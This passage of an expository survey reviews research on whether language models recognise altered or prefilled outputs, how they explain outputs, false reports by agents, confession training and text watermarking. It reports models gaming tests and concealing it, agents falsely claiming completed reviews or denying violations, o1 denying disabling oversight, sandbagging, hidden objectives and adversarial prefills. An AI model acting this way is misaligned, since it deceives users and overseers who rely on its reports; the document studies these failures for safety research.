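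Even with the warning, most results were only slightly above 50%, and many did not differ reliably from it. Models often failed to notice that half of their reasoning was missing. They did no better when asked to report changes while they were still reasoning. With about 200 questions in each of the two larger sets, the margin of error is around seven percentage points, so these tests could miss a small ability to detect changes, but not a large one.

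The complete replacements test self-recognition most directly, because another model wrote the whole text and there is no change of author within it to find. Detection was also poor here. When Qwen detected a replacement, it sometimes relied on a flaw unrelated to style, such as answer options listed in a different order than in the question.

Napa and colleagues then gave each model reasoning that another model had produced and asked it to find the changes. If a model could recognize its own way of reasoning, it should have done better when the reasoning was its own. On the general knowledge questions, no model's scores differed reliably between the two, and GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on other models' reasoning. The researchers conclude that any ability the models have to find changes is a general ability to spot faulty reasoning.

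These findings are compatible with the better results for Claude. The open models that Wang and colleagues tested also detected almost nothing, and Napa and colleagues could not include leading closed models because their interfaces do not let outsiders write into the reasoning. The tasks also differed, and describing a taste in gardens leaves much more room for personal style than solving an equation does.

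### Finding the altered passage

Models are usually worse at locating tampering than at noticing that something is wrong. Napa and colleagues told models that one step of the reasoning had been inserted, removed or reworded and asked them to find it. On the general knowledge questions, accuracy was in the low single digits for removed and reworded steps. For inserted steps, it ranged from 42.5% for GPT-OSS-120B to 89.5% for Qwen.

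The inserted step was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest, though, which stands out in a discussion of statistics or Korean history. In a separate test of whether the models noticed any change, the researchers used a sentence that was on topic but did not follow from what came before, and accuracy fell below chance. The few successes with subtler changes show which clues a model can use. For example, Kimi K2.5 found one deletion because the reasoning went through the answer options in order and skipped from G to I.

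In the experiment with 14 models, those best at detecting a replaced turn were among the worst at marking its foreign sentences. Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed sentences with false alarms, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.55. GPT-4o-mini probably wasn't better at recognizing foreign sentences, since the whole turn was foreign in most cases and a model could score well by marking many sentences indiscriminately. Claude Sonnet 4 recognized the bulleted turn about crime in Richmond as foreign but marked only one of its 13 sentences, the one that differed in tone from the rest.

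In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues studied the more natural case of a small change to a text the model otherwise wrote itself. One model wrote a story, the same model or a different one altered part of it, and the first model then had to identify the altered part. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied widely with the pair of models. Some models' changes were much easier to find than others', and one model could be good at finding another's changes without the reverse being true.

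Accuracy fell as the stories got longer, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find. A model may need text on both sides of a passage to detect a difference in style. If so, detection would be weakest at the start of a text, where a prefill goes.

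## How models explain an output they are asked to own

Language models can sometimes draw on their earlier internal state when a user asks whether they intended an earlier output. But they often make up the reasons they give for it. When someone has altered the output, models rarely attribute it to the alteration unless the user raises that possibility.

### Authorship, intention and endorsement

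Researchers often ask models, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" This question mixes up authorship (which program produced the words), intention (whether the model was already preparing to produce them), and endorsement (whether it stands by them now). A chatbot that gives a wrong date is the author of that date and may well have intended it in this sense, but it will usually withdraw the date when corrected.

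A model may apologize for a claim and still stand by it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models reply when a user disagrees with them. Of the replies that contained an apology, 58.7% maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1% of those without one. Models apologized more often when the user objected more strongly, so the apologies were largely a matter of politeness.

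Endorsement can also depend on whether an answer is presented as the model's own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick with an earlier answer shown as its own. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model.

A model asked to explain an output sometimes has no earlier intention to report. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model had to choose secretly from ten numbered options. After reading that instruction, the model was in the same internal state in every run, so no run could contain a secret choice specific to that run. The model settles on an option only when it has to name one, so any account of having chosen it earlier is false. When the researchers wrote a particular secret choice into the context, the model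 gave that option about 99.9% of its answer probability, which shows that it could keep to a choice already in the context.

This is compatible with the evidence that Llama-3.1-70B largely settles on a food before it starts describing one. There, the request already makes one food much more likely than the others. When a model's probabilities are instead spread evenly over many words, the software's random draw decides which one appears, so the question "did you mean that word?" has no good answer.

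### Inserting an intention into Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models consult their earlier internal state when asked if they meant to say something. He showed a model a sentence, for example about a painting that hung crookedly, and asked it to say immediately what word came to mind. He then filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

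That answer alone proves little, because anyone reading the conversation could see that the word did not fit. Lindsey therefore used concept injection, which is steering with a vector that represents a concept. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He added this vector only while the model read the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared in its reply. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the model said more often that it had meant the word.

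Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer claimed the word as intended. He plots the rates without stating them as percentages. Injection reduced disowning most in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and less in many of the older models. (The success rate of about 20% that other papers quote from this work comes from a separate test, in which Opus 4.1 had to notice an injected concept and name it.)

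Injecting the concept of an unrelated word did not reduce disowning as much as injecting the matching concept, so the effect was not only a result of disturbing the model. Injecting the matching concept afterwards, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant the word, did not reduce disowning either, so the concept had to be present before the word.

A model could answer by working out from the text what it would have said. The text never changed, so the new answers must have come from the altered activations. But a model that reconsidered the text would also use those activations, and Lindsey treats reconsidering the text and recalling an earlier intention as ends of a spectrum. The experiment shows that information stored earlier affects the answer, but not that the model keeps a record of having planned to say "bread". The later experiment on Llama-3.1-70B comes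 closer to a natural intention, because it swapped in vectors that the model itself had computed from a different request.

The models' explanations were less accurate than their verdicts. After an injection, Opus 4.1 made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, it confidently gave a plausible reason. In another, it found its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it. It didn't mention the real cause, a vector that Lindsey had added, in either case.

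### Harmful replies and the recognition gap

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put the same question to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion weights. They inserted the opening words of a reply to a harmful request, let the model finish the reply, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. They counted the requests where the inserted opening changed whether a safety classifier rated the reply safe. On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of these compromised replies.

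The model had written everything after the opening itself, so its claims of authorship were not plainly false. Its claims about intention were doubtful, though, because it would usually have refused if nobody had started the reply for it.

A low claim rate can also mean that a model disowns everything. The researchers therefore compare it with the rate for replies that nobody had altered:

recognition gap = P(claim | ordinary reply) − P(claim | compromised reply)

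Qwen3-14B had the largest gap. It claimed 86.8% of its ordinary replies and 12.7% of the compromised ones, a difference of 74 percentage points. Some of the other models did much worse:

| Model | Ordinary replies claimed | Compromised replies claimed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 34 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8 |
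| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9 |

Qwen3-4B claimed the fewest compromised replies of all ten models, but it also disowned 86% of its ordinary replies, the ones it produced without interference. On average, the ten models claimed only about 48% of their ordinary replies. This may be partly because the question "Was it an accident?" sounds like a complaint, and chat models tend to answer complaints with an apology.

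If a compromised reply counts as one the model should disown, balanced accuracy is 50% plus half the gap. That gives 87% for Qwen3-14B and about 61% for the average model.

The labels behind these figures are also rough. A classifier sorted the answers into claims and rejections, but many fit neither well. Some of Llama's "rejections" were refusals to discuss illegal activities, which don't show whether the model meant its earlier reply. Direct statements that the reply was intentional made up at most 11% of the claims in any model family.

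To find out whether models reacted to the insertion or to the harmful content, Nguyen and colleagues also tried harmless openings on unrelated subjects, such as photosynthesis. The two Qwen models they tested this way reacted only to harmful content. Over all requests, Qwen3-14B claimed replies with a harmless opening as often as its ordinary ones, about 84% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B reacted to both kinds of opening, but more strongly to harmful ones. Gemma 3 27B reacted more strongly to harmless ones, claiming 14% of replies with a harmless opening, 35% of those with a harmful one and 49% of its ordinary replies. But a passage about photosynthesis is a strange response to a harmful request, so Gemma may have noticed that the opening was irrelevant without recognizing that someone else had written it.

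### Asking about tampering instead

The same researchers also asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Over all 1,085 requests, Qwen3-14B disowned 58% of its altered replies when asked about intention, but when asked about tampering, it said that 99.9% of them had not been tampered with. It said the same of its ordinary replies, so its answers about tampering gave almost no information about whether a reply had been altered.

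Two other models did somewhat better. Llama 3.1 8B denied that 97.5% of its ordinary replies and 83.4% of the altered ones had been tampered with. The figures for Gemma 3 12B were 88.3% and 70.9%.

Qwen's two answers form a coherent account, "I didn't mean it, and nobody interfered", but it gives the wrong cause. The reasons that models gave for disowning a reply also suggest that they misidentify the cause. Nguyen and colleagues sorted 6,767 of these reasons into eight categories. Llama models mostly cited their policies, Qwen models mostly said they had not intended the reply, and Gemma models mostly cited a failure of their safety protocols. No category was for answers saying that someone else had written the opening, and only 0.4% of the answers fell outside the eight categories.

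The character assigned to a model also affects how well it recognizes its own outputs. When the researchers described the assistant as gullible and insecure, the recognition gap shrank to three points or less in all five models tested this way. Llama 3.1 8B then claimed only about 8% of its replies as its own, whether or not they had been altered. Qwen models still denied tampering almost every time.

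Training can improve a model's answers to the intention question without improving its answers to the tampering question. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine of the models to claim ordinary replies and disown compromised ones when asked about intention. All six models with at least 8 billion weights improved on requests from a collection not used in training. Llama 3.1 8B's gap rose from 21 points to between 63 and 67, depending on the training method, mostly because it claimed more of its ordinary replies. On the tampering question, which the training did not include, its gap fell from 13 points to 5 or less. Gemma 3 12B's gap on that question also shrank.

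A model that had learned to recognize an inserted opening should have improved on both questions, so the training probably taught the models how to answer a particular question. The training also made most of the models more likely to go along with a harmful opening, so it is a poor safeguard.

### Playfulness, typos and other invented causes

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered models' replies while the models were writing them. Nineteen open models, the largest with about 72 billion weights, answered 100 simple questions, such as how many days there are in a week. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Nobody asked the models about the change. Three of the nineteen models also judged, by majority vote, how the model had reacted in each reply.

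The odd words disturbed every model's predictions, raising average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement by 0.06 to 0.54 nats compared with the model's normal answers. Between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, included a remark that a word was out of place. But fewer than 0.1% of all replies mentioned that a word had been replaced, and the highest rate for any model was 1.3%, for Qwen2.5-14B.

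Some replies that the judges counted as aware were still wrong about what happened. Qwen2.5-72B listed the days of the week as "Hammock, Monday, Tuesday" and so on, then wrote that "hammock" was a typo that should be "Sunday". Qwen2.5-14B described a substitution but wrote that it was in the user's question.

In other replies, the models made up a cause. After writing "scarf" several times, Gemma 3 27B explained, "I was trying to be playful." Qwen2.5-72B apologized for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to say "That's all!" Qwen2.5-14B suggested that the user had typed "doormat" by mistake. One would expect these explanations from a model guessing from the text, because jokes, slips and typos are common reasons for an odd word in ordinary writing, while software rarely swaps words mid-sentence.

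As with entropy, a rise in surprisal doesn't show that a model has judged who wrote the text. The models with the largest rises also weren't the ones that commented most often. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest rise and remarked on an odd word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise about a third as large and remarked on one in 46% of replies.

The method also made it hard for models to explain themselves clearly, because the software kept replacing words while they tried to comment on them. In 62% to 97% of replies, the model became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. Cetoli also tried a strong hint, replacing "the" with "Mandela effect", the name for a false memory that many people share. Models then remarked on the oddity slightly more often, but almost none reported a substitution.

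People also defend choices they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people pick the better of two chatbot responses and explain their choice. In some cases, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

Wu then told 15 language models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine models almost always corrected this claim, which was easy because their real choice was still in the conversation. The other six accepted the claim between 4% and 33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one response "unhelpful and repetitive". After being told that it had preferred that response, the model praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant".

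In another version, the first answer contained only the letter of the chosen response, with no reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Its real choice was still visible, so it had apparently relied on finding its earlier arguments in the text. Six models still corrected the mistake almost every time, but they could have done this by reading the letter, which requires no memory of choosing.

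### Introspection or a plausible story

Most of these results suggest that models infer a plausible explanation from the transcript, much as an outside reader would. The explanation changes with the wording of the question, the character the model plays and, in some models, the harmfulness of the text. It can also be right, as when one model in the experiments by Wang and colleagues disowned a deliberately corrupted passage because spaces were missing, which any reader could have noticed.

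Inference from the text cannot explain Lindsey's result, because the injection changed the answers while the text stayed the same. But the result may still fall short of introspection in a strong sense. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions. The report must depend on internal information that is not recoverable from the input, and it must come from a representation of the model's own state, not just from that state's effects on the output. The intention experiment meets the first condition but doesn't establish the second, because a simple check of whether "bread" fits the stored activations could produce the same answers. Lindsey suggests a mechanism of this kind.

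Singh and colleagues also tested whether models can tell that a concept has been injected. They added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often mistook this for an injection, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual. This criticism applies less directly to the intention experiment, where an injection made the models less likely to report a problem if the concept matched the inserted word. If the models were detecting only unusual activity, the injection should have made them more likely to report a problem.

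The two readings also apply to different parts of an answer. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) presents evidence that models can detect that a concept was injected but often make up which one it was. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detecting the injection and naming the concept to separate circuits in different layers. Something similar may happen when a model explains an output. A real but crude signal that a word does not fit could produce the "no", and ordinary text prediction could then supply the reason.

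A yes-or-no answer can also hide such a signal. In all 190 scorable trials in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B reported that nobody had changed its internal activity, although researchers had changed it in 94 of them. Its stated confidence still predicted somewhat better than chance (AUROC 0.65) whether the report was correct. Only two of the eight models in that experiment showed this pattern.

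A more direct test checks whether a report and the behavior it describes have the same internal cause. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) did this for preferences that models acquired in training. The models began to act on the new preferences long before they could describe them accurately, and the accurate descriptions appeared to use the same localized part of the network as the behavior. A user who sees only the chat cannot run this test, and an accurate explanation may read the same as an invented one.

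## Models that falsely deny what they did

A false denial can have three sources. The record may be missing from the model's context, as when a teacher asks a model whether it wrote an essay that it produced in a student's chat. The model may be reluctant to claim anything uncertain, like GPT-5, which said it had written none of the programs in one authorship test. Or the model may misreport something that its context shows. Misreporting matters most to people who delegate work to AI agents, because they often read only the agent's final report of what it did.

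Agents use tools to open files, run programs and send messages, and the transcript records each tool call and its result. An agent can deny an action it took or invent one it never took, such as reading a file. Denial and invention are hard to separate because an invented action often conceals an omission. A denial is deceptive only if the model registers the truth and gives a false answer anyway. Showing this is much harder than showing that the answer is false.

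### Early cases

In December 2024, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published follow-up interviews with models that had just acted against their overseers. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) reports that in these interviews OpenAI's o1 mostly kept denying malicious actions such as disabling an oversight mechanism. The questions followed the actions in the same conversation, so o1 still had a record of what it had done. But such tests give a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal, so they show little about how often it would lie in ordinary work.

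Four months later, the research group Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it claimed to have taken actions it never took. OpenAI blamed the model's training, in which graders had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

### Claiming to have read everything

False reports are still common in newer models, even when nobody gives them a reason to lie. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, such as a payments service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped their reviews. The files fit within every model's context window, and the researchers counted a file as touched if the agent had seen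 even one line unique to it.

Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file entirely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. They claimed a complete review in 53% of those incomplete runs, did not disclose the gap in another 28%, and admitted skipping files in only 20%. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, all newer than its fix for o3, gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs.

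Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates do not apply to all agent work.

Some of the false claims may occur because the main agent lacks a full record of what was read. An agent can delegate reading to subagents, and the researchers' transcript includes everything the subagents read, while the main agent may receive only their summaries. When the researchers required delegation, Claude models touched every file more often, but a larger share of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Delegation can't explain all of the false claims, because Opus 5 apparently doesn't use subagents unless asked, and it still claimed a complete review in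 36 of its 61 incomplete runs.

A model's rate of misreporting its work can also differ greatly between tests. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's own evaluation found that Fable 5 summarized coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the file-review experiment, Fable 5 claimed a complete review in 74% of the 53 runs, out of 100, in which it did not touch every file. The two percentages measure different things.

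### Hiding a broken rule

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models small programming tasks that they could not complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Ozer and Nti instructed the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They counted an episode as cheating if the model edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the contradictory test. They then examined the model's reasoning and final report.

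| Model | Episodes with cheating, of 120 | Cheating explained clearly | Conflict recognized, then concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% |

The last column covers reports that left out the conflict or presented the code as following the specification. Many other reports disclosed the conflict only partly. One task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the faulty test expected 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol added a special case for that value and described it to the user as a "calibration expectation". It also reported that all five tests passed, which was true but misleading.

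Kimi K3 cheated as often as Qwen3.7-Plus but disclosed every case at least partly, so breaking a rule and hiding it are separate behaviors. The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 episodes. When Ozer and Nti told the models that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in 280 further episodes. Some of the original cheating may therefore have happened because the models interpreted unclear instructions differently, though that would not excuse leaving the conflict out of the report.

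Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested agents on tasks in which one fact, such as a line in a policy, determined whether an action was allowed. They asked each agent for a report at the end and compared it with a log of its actions. After reading the decisive fact, Gemma 4 took the forbidden action in 13% of episodes and gave a false report after 5% of those violations. The corresponding rates were 5% and 7% for gpt-oss-20b, 3% and 71% for Muse-Glimmer-30B, and 2% and 46% for Qwen3.8-27B. Muse was therefore much more likely than Gemma to lie about a violation, but it committed fewer violations, so it gave false reports about them in only about 2% of its episodes, compared with 0.7% of Gemma's.

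In many of the false reports, the agent had acted, then asked for permission as if it had not, and after being refused, said it had been unable to complete the action. Across 1,081 violations, 70% of reports were false after such a request, compared with 8% otherwise. Muse gave false reports at about the same rate with or without the request, but for Gemma and gpt-oss the request strongly predicted a false report.

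Asking a model general questions about its conduct is a poor substitute for checking what it did. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 86% of the programming episodes. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of just 0.04 between models' direct predictions of their own behavior and what they did. The models also understated their harmful behavior, but much less when asked about AI assistants in general. A model answering a hypothetical question has no record of its conduct to misreport, so its answers are unreliable predictions rather than denials of a known act.

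### Telling a lie from an error

An observer can often prove a report false by checking it against a log. It is harder to show that the model knew the report was false, and Smyth and colleagues do not try to. Their agents might have claimed a complete review because review reports usually include that claim, much as models in the word-replacement experiments made up ordinary reasons for an odd word.

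Some false reports are probably honest mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 of the false claims it found (69%) as overstatements of success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project. The agent probably didn't mean to deceive, since it had done nearly all the work.

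Fayyazi and colleagues describe their agents' false reports as knowing because the agents had the facts in context. When they inserted the true activity log before the report, false reports fell only from 80% to 71% in the episodes where the agent had asked for permission too late, so a missing record was not the main cause. But a model can have a fact in its context and fail to use it. The researchers could predict false reports moderately well from the agent's activations just before it wrote them (AUROC 0.75), but a classifier that used only the text did about as well, so the activations add little evidence of hidden knowledge.

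Another possible sign of intent is that false statements appear only where they help. In older customer-service tests, Fayyazi and colleagues found that agents made a false statement that would justify the action, such as "booked within 24 hours", before 26% of 227 forbidden changes and none of 667 allowed ones. Honest error would produce much the same pattern as deliberate fabrication. An agent that misread the booking time would sincerely state the wrong time, then make a change that was forbidden because of the actual time.

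A model's written reasoning can give better evidence. In 97% of the 467 episodes with cheating, Ozer and Nti's two model judges agreed that the reasoning showed the model recognizing the conflict. In 35%, the model considered whether someone would notice. Before one misleading report, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included "I wonder if the grader would catch it". That makes an innocent mistake unlikely, but a model can recognize a conflict without deciding to hide it. It might also consider the conflict too minor to mention.

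Reasoning can also support a model's honesty. In *Trilemma* (2026), where agents had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, one agent reasoned that any answer would be false or reveal a colleague's secret, so it posted nothing. About a quarter of the agents in that experiment treated the situation as constructed for them. If a model thinks it is being tested, a false statement may be weaker evidence of how it would treat a real user.

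Evidence from models' written reasoning may become scarcer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Newer models also aren't always more honest. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

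A denial is most clearly deliberate when the model was instructed to make it. Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to pursue a hidden objective, such as booking only one airline despite higher prices, and to keep it secret. When asked directly, it never admitted having one. This shows that the model obeyed instructions to deceive, but not that it tends to lie unprompted.

### Training models to admit errors

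Li and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 to admit simple mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions and paired each with a right answer and a wrong one, which made 770 short conversations. In each, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the model answered honestly.

Although none of these examples involved hidden objectives, the trained model almost always admitted to having one when asked. The F1 score for detecting hidden objectives rose from 0 to 0.98, with false confessions in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. The model remained as capable of carrying out the objective as before. It also disclosed its instructions whether or not it had succeeded in carrying them out, so the result is closer to revealing a secret instruction than to reporting an action.

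Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that after training on the conversations, which include deliberate errors, the model made more factual mistakes on similar questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this kind of side effect by putting the honest persona in a separate add-on, which is switched off during the model's normal work.

### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different way to reward models. After the model answers, a system message asks it to confess by listing the instructions it should have followed, assessing whether it followed each one, and noting any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession does not change the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

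Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty should pay even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. It earns more by cheating. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time, but the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick. Honesty earns more whenever

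P(judge accepts a true confession) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge that was bad at counting words to grade the model's main answers. The model learned to fool the judge by labeling its sentences with false word counts. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. The argument is less convincing for subtle misconduct that leaves little evidence.

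OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to induce misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed instructions. The share of violations it failed to confess therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of cases and 44% if it misbehaved in 10% of them.

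OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model much more likely to admit misbehavior outright instead of saying it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to avoid a score that would block its deployment. An outside observer would find that motive harder to check than the wrong answers.

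A confession also covers only what the request asks about, while a model's reasoning may reveal a problem nobody had thought of. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may confess more accurately than an outside monitor because it can draw on its own activations from when it did the work. They had not yet tested whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own transcripts than for another model's. Such a test would show whether confession depends on access to those activations or only on careful reading.

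Agents can also be trained to report misconduct as it happens. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to call a reporting tool whenever it acted covertly. This reduced its rate of successful, undetected misbehavior from 56% to 6%, though determined attempts to defeat the method still weakened it.

Punishing misconduct without rewarding honest reports can make concealment worse. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models an agent that earns 1 for passing a task's tests and nothing if a monitor catches it cheating. In a simplified version, if the monitor catches a share d of cheating, an agent facing an impossible task does better to report the problem only when

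r > 1 − d

where r is the reward for that report. If the monitor catches 60% of cheating, r must exceed 0.4. If the agent learns to hide its cheating and the monitor catches only 20%, r must exceed 0.8. A reward that high creates a different problem, because an agent that finds honest work costly may call solvable tasks impossible. The proposed remedy is for the developer to check a sample of those reports.

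## Watermarks in generated text

A watermark lets a provider check whether its model produced a text without asking the model. As the model writes, software uses a secret key to make some word choices slightly more likely. This leaves a statistical pattern that readers cannot see but anyone with the key can test for. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now watermark at least some of their models' text, but few people outside these companies can run the test. Claude models did not yet watermark their text when Granta asked Claude about a story in May 2026.

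### Counting favored words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that works at the step where software picks the next token:

1. The software combines the key with the preceding token, or several preceding tokens, to get a starting number for a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into favored tokens and the rest. The favored tokens make up a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, such as 25%.
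3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every favored token.
4. It converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token at random, as usual.

With δ = 2, the odds of picking a favored token are about 7.4 times higher. If the favored tokens had a combined probability of 25%, that probability rises to 71%. But if a token that is not favored had a probability of 99%, the probability of picking a favored one rises only from 1% to 7%, so the software rarely replaces a word that the context requires. The set of favored tokens changes with the preceding token, so the model does not overuse any particular word.

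A detector needs the key and the text but not the model. For each token, it works out the favored list again and checks whether the token is on it. It then calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where g is the number of favored tokens in the text, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the favored share of the vocabulary. Chance alone would give γT favored tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. If T is 200 and γ is 0.25, the detector expects 50 favored tokens. If it finds 90,

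z = (90 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 40 / 6.12 ≈ 6.5

Someone writing without the key would produce that many favored tokens less than once in a billion texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which gives about three false alarms per 100,000 texts. In this example, 75 favored tokens would exceed that threshold.

Researchers can therefore calculate the detector's false-alarm rate, but they can only estimate a model's rate of false claims by testing it. The calculation assumes that each token is an independent draw. If the watermark happens to favor "Obama" after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name many times could look watermarked. The detector can avoid this by counting each repeated phrase only once.

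In a test with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector found the watermark in 98.4% of about 500 texts, each 200 tokens long, generated by OPT-1.3B, a small open model. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorized from human writing.

### Choosing words by tournament

Adding a constant to the scores changes the model's probabilities, which can slightly reduce quality. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, can instead leave the probabilities unchanged on average and hide the pattern in the random choice itself. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, sets out the method. It uses m keys, and for each key k and candidate token x, the software calculates

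value = hash(k, preceding tokens, x) mod 2

The hash always gives the same value, 0 or 1, for the same inputs, but the value looks random to anyone without the key. The software draws 2^m candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In the first round, the candidate with the higher value under the first key wins each pair, with ties broken at random. The winners are paired again and compared under the second key, and so on until one token remains. A detector with the keys averages the values over the text. The average is about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text.

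Suppose there is only one round, and the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 50% each. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability rises to 75%. When the preceding words are different, the key may give "grey" the higher value instead, and overall each word still appears half the time. But the chosen word has a value of 1 in 62.5% of cases. If the model had given one word 98% and the other 2%, that figure would be only 51%, so predictable text carries little of the watermark.

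Google tested watermarking's effect on quality by serving a watermarked model to some Gemini users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other users' ratings. Across nearly 20 million responses, it found no statistically significant difference. Google ran the test itself and published only aggregate results, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out. The test did not measure how often the detector finds the watermark.

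Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version on the open models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On 500 open-ended questions, the watermark affected the answers no more than changing the random seed did. On programming problems, it made no measurable difference to Gemma's success rate but lowered Llama's from 63.8% to 60.7%.

OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, also favors certain words without changing their overall frequency. Its first author, Xiang Li, explained the idea in an interview with Fan (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. If a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold", half of the possible keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. In some earlier schemes, the key and the preceding words could completely determine the next word, which made a model's answers to a repeated question less varied. textGrain limits how much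 of the model's randomness the key can remove.

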